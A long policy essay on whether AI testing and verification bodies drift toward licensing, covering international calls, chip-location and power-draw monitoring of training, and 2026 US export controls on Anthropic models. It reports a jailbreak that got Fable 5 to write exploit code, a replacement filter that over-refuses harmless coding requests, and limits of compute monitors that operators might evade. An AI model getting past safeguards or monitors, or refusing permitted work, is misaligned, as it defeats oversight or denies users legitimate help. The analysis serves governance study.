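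The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give outside evaluators enough access to a model to assess its risks. This request comes closest to licensing, but the leaders do not say who would make the tests mandatory. A company could satisfy the wording with a firm internal rule, or a government could write the duty into law, as the EU already has for the most capable models. Neither would be licensing unless someone had the power to refuse permission after a bad result, and the leaders do not specify which results would justify refusal or who would decide. Still, a licensing agency would need tests like these, so meeting the request would make licensing easier to introduce later.

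They want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The International Network could do some of this without a new mandate, since its members already compare their methods.

The request that critics will care about most is for UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The wording is cautious. States would explore the idea before creating anything. An institution that enables verification might only supply methods and equipment, whereas the IAEA sends its own inspectors. Convening states means calling a meeting, at which governments could decide to do nothing.

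The leaders also name no thresholds. That is a serious gap for anyone who defends the Call as an example of the if-then stance, which depends on agreeing beforehand what would count as evidence. If another alarming incident happened next month and governments reacted by creating a powerful institution, they would be acting much as Higgs describes. Supporters could prevent this by first settling the thresholds and what each would trigger. Until they do, critics have good reason to doubt that an upgrade would follow the announced plan.

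Reports differ on how many countries' leaders signed. The official text carries 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries, although its list of places includes the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The text remained open for endorsement, so another leader may have signed in between.

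The signatories include Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India at that point. Only five of the International Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the broadcaster NRK that the Call involved no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. He described it as a promise to make rules, not the rules themselves. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, also quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, who said that a prime minister's signature does not control what an American company develops. Norway plans to follow up the Call when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according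 to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who signed the request for an institution, chaired a similar body, the Financial Stability Board, from 2011 to 2018. The Board coordinates the authorities that supervise banks and markets. The G20 created it in April 2009, during the banking crisis, by deliberately strengthening a smaller discussion group, and it still exists. But its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and it does not license banks. An AI institution on the same model could press national regulators to keep their promises but would have no power over developers.

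### What AI companies have asked for

Two of the companies that an international body would oversee asked for something stronger than the Call. In early June 2026, Anthropic said that AI developers, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). This conditional proposal has a recognisable trigger, though people could argue for a long time about whether a model has "built" its successor or only helped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an expert at a New York think tank described the plan as an unprecedented arms control regime and expected it to be difficult to achieve.

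OpenAI followed within about a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). They wanted to give safety research and society time to keep up.

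In early July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies access to the technology if they follow the rules. He named the IAEA as one of his models, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the IAEA has no power over companies and cannot slow anything down. An organisation that could slow frontier development would be closer to the failed Baruch Plan of 1946.

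Altman's way of enforcing the rules also resembles the money-laundering blacklist more than nuclear inspection. If the best models were available only to participants, a country that stayed outside would be at a serious disadvantage, even though no treaty obliged it to join. Washington might find this attractive because the United States would lead the forum. A government with no AI industry of its own would have little real choice, so the reply that it had consented would be unconvincing.

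OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also suggests a looser arrangement, in which strong national institutions could evaluate models at home and then establish shared methods through a network. The International Network already does roughly this. Its members could go further by accepting one another's test results, which would need an agreement among ten governments but no new organisation.

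In late July, staff from several competing AI companies also asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Their request is a clear case of the if-then stance because it separates having the tools from using them.

Marc Andreessen would call these large companies "bootleggers", meaning firms that welcome regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, particularly about a forum that decides who gets access to the technology. It is less convincing for a general slowdown, which would cost the leading companies a great deal of revenue. Their motives hardly matter for premise 2, because a preparatory body that wants a larger mandate would have powerful allies either way, and these companies have already made their support public.

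### A possible job for the Network

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, have made the proposal that most directly links an existing preparatory body to enforcement. They want governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They have suggested that the network of AI safety institutes is well placed to help verify compliance.

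This is what critics fear, and the organisers say it openly. Carrying it out would make the Network a very different body, because its members would need a legal right to examine models in other countries, even when the developers object. Members would also have to agree on a pass mark and find staff, and the United States could withhold its agreement. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on any red lines for the Network to verify.

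Government leaders gave the Network a smaller role at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. They mention the September Call as part of the groundwork but do not repeat its request for an international institution. They promise only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reporting.

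The declaration leaves oversight with national governments. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, which is strong language for a voluntary text. The Network's methods could become firmer requirements if a national authority recognised them. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training, but no international body decides when they should do so.

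The Dutch government's page lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries include Britain, France and Japan, none of which was on the September list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, instead counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Red Lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

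Seven weeks earlier, supporters had asked for an institution with a role in verification. The governments that met in Paris accepted common methods and national oversight. The two groups overlap only partly, so this is not quite a retreat, but it suggests that a larger mandate becomes harder to agree on as more of the important AI countries join the discussion.

### Who would have to agree

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, and Altman called for common standards (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). That week, António Guterres requested a risk framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*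 (2026).

Despite calls for an upgrade, no government or assembly has yet given the Network, the UN Panel or a new institution the power to verify anything.

The nuclear comparison also makes agreement look harder for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union supported comprehensive safeguards partly because the duties fell on other countries, while their own weapons programmes stayed exempt. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would do little to control frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Both governments would have to accept inspections of their own industries, which is closer to what the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

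Other governments could still act without them. The 20 countries and the EU could require tests before companies sell models in their markets, and few developers would want to give up all those customers. That would be binding control, and for an accelerationist it might be nearly as bad as a global licence. But each of those governments can already regulate its own market, and the EU has begun to do so without giving any international body more power.

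## Whether verification research makes control more likely

Governments could already agree to limit AI development, but they would have no reliable way to check on one another. Researchers are trying to develop one. Critics can object to this work without accusing anyone of wanting power, because if checking becomes easy, governments that rejected control because they couldn't enforce it may decide they want it.

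### How a cheaper tool can change a vote

The American law professor Eugene Volokh gives the general form of this argument in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where a first decision, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a second decision, which you oppose. This can happen because the first decision makes the second easier to carry out. For example, gun registration makes confiscation more likely even if nobody changes their mind about guns. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, but once owners have registered, it can search only the homes of those who don't hand their guns in.

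Volokh also imagines a vote on street cameras. Sixty per cent of voters would like cameras with face recognition, 20 per cent would like cameras without it, and 20 per cent want no cameras. But 30 per cent of each of the first two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 per cent and fail, while a proposal for plain cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so it gets the full 60 per cent, and the voters who wanted plain cameras have helped bring about something they opposed.

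The argument holds only if enough people to tip the decision already favour the second step but hold back because of its cost, and if the first step lowers that cost. If most voters disliked face recognition itself, installing cameras would not change the result. Volokh adds that refusing the first step can backfire, because voters may punish what looks like obstinacy and end up adopting the second. He also admits that it is generally very hard to tell whether one law caused another or the second would have come anyway.

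### A toy example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments are considering a broad ban on training new frontier models. They think it would prevent harm worth 100, sacrifice benefits worth 70 and cost 50 to enforce. The net value is 100 − 70 − 50 = −20, so they reject it. Researchers then find cheaper ways to check compliance, which cut the cost of enforcement to 20. The net value is now +10, so the governments adopt the ban.

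The research made a difference because the ban was worth 30 before subtracting the cost of enforcement, which is less than the old enforcement cost and more than the new one. If governments had expected the ban to prevent harm worth only 60, they would have rejected it even with free enforcement. If they had expected 130, they would have adopted it at the old cost. Cheaper checks therefore matter for governments that are already close to wanting control.

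The ban is now an improvement by the governments' own figures. A critic has to argue that those figures are wrong, perhaps because governments undervalue what AI would bring. If the ban actually forgoes benefits worth 90, it leaves people 10 worse off, and the old cost of enforcement was preventing a harmful ban. This position is coherent, but it depends on premise 5, that control is worse than the risks.

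Supporters of the research reply that it also changes which rules governments can enforce. Suppose a narrow rule that bans only the most dangerous training runs would prevent harm worth 90 and block benefits worth 20. Telling the forbidden runs from the permitted ones would cost 100 before the research and 25 after it. The last column of the table shows what happens if a frightening incident makes governments raise their estimates of the harm by half.

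| | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Cost of enforcement | Net value | Net value after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban, before the research | 100 | 70 | 50 | −20 | +30 |
| Narrow rule, before the research | 90 | 20 | 100 | −30 | +15 |
| Broad ban, after the research | 100 | 70 | 20 | +10 | +60 |
| Narrow rule, after the research | 90 | 20 | 25 | +45 | +90 |

In calm times, governments adopt the narrow rule if they have the research and nothing if they don't, so the research makes some control more likely. After the incident, governments with the research still choose the narrow rule, while those without it choose the broad ban. An accelerationist who expects such an incident might therefore prefer that the research exist. This reply has a weakness, because the broad ban also has a positive value once the checks are in place, and a later government could decide to widen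 the rule.

People who design AI agreements argue that better verification would make controls less disruptive and agreements more likely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the last resort is to shut down the whole facility. Reliable checks would let permitted work continue. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to raise political will for an agreement, which is very close to what the critics fear.

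### Twenty years of listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much like an earthquake, so a ban on testing depends on telling the two apart. At a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), American weapons scientists then published ways of hiding a test, and the Eisenhower administration could not rebut the claim that a full ban would be hard to verify. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

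Poor verification led to a narrower rule in that case, whereas in the toy example it leads to a broader one. The narrow ban was easier to check because each government could detect atmospheric tests by its own means. The reply depends on the broad ban being easier to check for AI. That is probably true, since an inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power more easily than which programs it is running.

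In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for detecting seismic events. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by a member of the Group, traces the idea to two Swedish researchers who had concluded that occasional meetings achieved nothing. The Group worked out how stations should record signals, share data and send them to common centres. It ran global trials in 1984 and 1991, mainly on natural earthquakes, and began a third in 1995 that involved more than 50 countries.

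Scientists could detect tests long before the ban. In a 1969 study, seismologists from ten countries judged that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere. After the Cold War, researchers compared a Norwegian seismic station's records with American and Soviet lists of tests, and PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that the station had recorded every test on the lists. But earlier talks on a full ban had failed, and the negotiations that produced the treaty began only in 1994, after both countries had stopped testing. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, weeks after the Group's last meeting, and a preparatory commission in Vienna took over the software from the third trial.

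Good detection of nuclear tests was not enough to secure the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force. Corden points out that senators also needed to be confident that American weapons would stay reliable without tests.

### Twenty-one ways to check for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In September 1991 its members asked government experts to examine possible ways of verifying compliance, strictly "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993. Its *Report* (1993) lists 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. The experts assessed whether each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted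 work, what it would require, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

The experts found no single measure that could show whether a country was making biological weapons, but some combinations could provide useful information. Britain had held a trial inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands had held one at a large vaccine factory. All three governments said the access had not compromised commercial secrets. The experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention.

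In 1994 the Convention's members set up a new group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, included considering the VEREX measures where appropriate. Critics can fairly cite VEREX as a technical study that led to treaty negotiations within about a year. But in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still lists compliance and verification among its subjects.

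### What the two histories suggest about cause

The quality of verification does not fully explain why governments adopted a full nuclear test ban but not the biological protocol. Seismologists could detect large tests for about 25 years before governments adopted the full ban, so good tools were not enough to bring it about. Governments also agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1963 test ban without any international verification.

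In the nuclear case, the politics changed first. The Group's work then gave negotiators a tested design, which probably sped up agreement and helped to answer the old objection about cheating. In the biological case, most governments were willing, but weak verification tools gave the United States a respectable reason to refuse. This fits the toy example fairly well, because research helped governments that already leaned towards an agreement but did little to persuade them to want one. Two cases can't show how large the effect is, especially as they differ in technology and politics.

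### Finding and counting chips

Current AI verification research mostly concerns the specialised chips that train and run large models. One method estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with a secret key built into it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer.

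*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department could ask exporters or buyers to run this check from time to time. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. American lawmakers may therefore mandate, for purely national reasons, a tool that an international limit on training would also need. This is the most likely way for verification research to lead to control, because the US government already has the legal power to restrict chip exports.

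Counting every chip is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 top-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all of them and only three firms make the memory they need.

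### Checking what a data centre is computing

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must also be able to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. When many chips train a model together, they usually compute in step and pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips can detect such training when an operator hides it in work declared as inference. A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applied the same idea to the current supplied to a single Nvidia chip.

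Inspectors could also monitor the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, without altering the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector's equipment convert all the traffic into hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing them. If the inspector later asked, the owner would have to show that the work it declared matches the hashes.

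These methods work best when the owner cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that nobody had systematically tested programs that classify computing work against owners who try to disguise it. It also said that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation. The October experiment partly answers this for a site that claims to run only inference, but an operator whose chips did not train in step might still escape notice.

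### Testing a model without seeing it

Evaluators want to test a company's model, and the company doesn't want them to copy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a solution that uses security features in recent chips. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Both inspect the test code, but neither sees the other's input, and both learn only the result. The Board doubts that this would withstand every government's attacks. For the most sensitive work, it suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together.

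Protected access keeps the model secret but does not help anyone interpret its evaluation scores. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) accepts that evaluators cannot yet certify a model as safe, but still proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause a model's development if its risks were unacceptable.

Another part of the Board's brief gives more direct evidence to critics who suspect a link between verification and licensing. It describes an arrangement in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for this notice before providing the computing power. The brief says this "could enable a licensing system for AI developers". It says that it does not speak for the UN, but it comes from scientists who advise the UN.

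### Which tools have ordinary uses

The sorting below is approximate, because engineers often find new uses for old tools.

| Method | Role in a limit on training | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shows whether declared chips have moved | Export controls, tracing stolen chips |
| Searching for hidden data centres | Finds chips outside the agreement | Few, apart from intelligence work |
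| Detecting training from power use | Catches forbidden training at a declared site | Few |
| Fingerprinting traffic | Supports checks on declared work | Showing a customer or regulator what a system did |
| Chips that stop without a renewed permit | Enforces the limit directly | Disabling stolen or smuggled chips |
| Evaluation with protected access | Needed only if the rule depends on test results | Safety testing, purchasing, protecting trade secrets |

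In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. He adds that monitoring training runs is less useful for rules based on legal liability or on companies reporting their own safety results. A critic who accepts such rules could therefore consistently support protected evaluation and oppose power meters in data centres.

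Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, and he says openly that he wants governments to keep that option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the same institute, would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, which is licensing. Scher and colleagues also expect finer checks on chips to allow more safe use with fewer inspections. Volokh thinks it can be rational to distrust modest proposals from groups that also want much larger ones, and critics could reasonably apply that to this institute's work. His argument is a weaker reason to distrust the location checks that Congress wants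 for export control.

### Koonin's doubt that the tools can work

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI is structurally harder to verify than nuclear or biological weapons. Like Thierer, he contrasts uranium with computing power that anyone can buy. He also notes that the methods are public and that developers can copy a finished model in seconds. Training a fairly large model on rented computers, he says, looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. If he is right, the cost of enforcement in the toy example stays near 50 whatever researchers do, which is a reason to worry less that their work will make control more likely.

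Koonin overstates his case about the largest models. Barnett estimates that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, roughly the scale that satellites can find, and the power experiments suggest that inspectors could learn something once inside. His case is stronger for finished models. A handful of chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and Barnett agrees that a government probably could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

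Koonin's argument also gets stronger over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take between about seven months and two years. Barnett acknowledges that to keep a limit effective, governments would have to lower it, inspect smaller sites and perhaps restrict research. This is a better argument for the critics than cheap enforcement, because a narrow rule that stops working creates pressure for a broader one. Volokh calls this pattern the "enforcement need" slippery slope.

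Koonin favours narrow agreements where verification is more practical, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave, and he expects progress there to make future oversight easier. If easier verification makes control more likely, this research would too, although Koonin rejects comprehensive control of AI development.

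## Voluntary testing in the United States and the charge of de facto licensing

The closest AI example of what critics fear comes from the United States. A small government office began by testing models that companies chose to share, and less than three years later OpenAI held back a general release until the White House was satisfied. Some people call the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires permission but developers cannot in practice release a model without it. This happened under national authority, and no international body took part.

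### A testing office with a shrinking mission

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that doesn't regulate companies. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests.

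In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A week earlier he had told an awards ceremony that the government would check models but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The office now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's newest name.

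More companies joined even as CAISI's mission narrowed. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers, though it still couldn't compel them to do anything. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed up, and CAISI had renegotiated its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. White House officials began to consider reviewing such models before release.

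Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president could make a review compulsory. They examined three laws he might use, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry in support of national defence, and thought none of them provided a sound basis for doing so. They suggested that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model. They argued that companies would have good reason to agree, because a voluntary scheme was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one.

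Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had rejected a broader draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns (BGR Group (2026)). The final text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

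The most relevant promise in the order is in section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only how officials may read that section, and a later section preserves any authority that other laws give to government departments. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one such law, on export controls, which was not among the three that Ball and Frazier had considered.

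### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

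The report reached the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

This was a literal licence requirement, but it applied only to exports of two models already on the market. Other developers and American users needed no permission.

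The controls ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. On 30 June he wrote that exports of both models no longer needed a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Although the legal requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have the model.

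Anthropic had made concessions by then. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for official research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

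The evidence probably did not justify the reaction. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick explained the outcome by saying officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but no developer could check a model against that standard in advance.

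The if-then stance requires agreement beforehand on what evidence would justify a restriction, and there was none. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably score low on added ability.

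### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under controls. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

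Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes it as inviting companies to take part in cybersecurity tests. The official who confirmed the framework to reporters gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published the text by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or even who had access to it.

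### Conner's charge and the government's answer

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the charge most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. In his view, every request the administration made after it took Anthropic's models offline carried an implied threat.

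He worries most about favouritism. Without published rules, he says, a president could let one political party use a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure and court review, so he doesn't oppose all government control of AI releases. An accelerationist can accept his account of what happened without supporting this remedy.

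The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary. The White House contrasts its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's supposedly top-down approach (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Sacks said during the Anthropic dispute that the administration hoped the company would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026), and that is roughly what happened. In late September six large companies signed a Joint Commitment with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball calls this self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a positive step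 in many ways.

The GPT-5.6 case supports Conner's argument better than the Anthropic case does. Commerce issued a formal order restricting Anthropic's models after their release. Two weeks after seeing this happen to its main competitor, OpenAI changed its plans before release without any order. For those twelve days, OpenAI needed permission in practice for a general launch.

But two models in one summer are too few to establish a settled regime. No developer is known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. OpenAI was also lobbying for a larger federal role that month and had its own reasons to cooperate. Conner's description fits June and July 2026 well, but whether it still fits depends largely on a document that the White House has kept secret. That secrecy makes it hard to believe the White House's assurance that everything is voluntary.

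### Who wanted the power

The critics' second premise is that a preparatory body or its allies seek a larger mandate. The record, shown in the table, suggests that CAISI's staff did not use their tests to gain a say over releases, so CAISI is not a good example of this.

| Decision | Who took it | Power used | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Commerce Secretary, amid a struggle among White House and Treasury officials | Export controls | Seems to have tested the model beforehand, with little influence |
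| Lift the restrictions (30 June) | Commerce Secretary | Export controls | Tested the old and new safeguards |
| Limit GPT-5.6 (26 June) | OpenAI, at the administration's request | None | Peripheral |
| Decide which models the June order covers | Director of the National Security Agency | Executive order | None specified, though NIST advises on the wider scheme |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the decisions on both companies' models. The people who mattered were political figures, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). The same article described Lutnick's controls as effectively a licensing regime before Conner did.

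CAISI weakened while the government's control grew. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, though an official told reporters that his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

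By November the office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

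This is therefore closest to the fourth route, in which a government uses legal power it already has and a preparatory body's tools make that easier, and is not mission creep. The fit is loose, because a private company's report set off the June controls and CAISI's tests seem to have been more useful in ending them. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, which gave officials a respectable reason to lift the controls.

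Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart and at least three times the staff, and Transformer judges it more influential within government. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit it with finding weaknesses in their latest models. Yet it has no power to block a release. The United States took models offline despite having the weaker evaluator, probably because the leading companies are American and the US government has legal powers over them that Britain lacks. This comparison doesn't support the idea that a capable testing body produces control, though two countries are too few to settle the matter.

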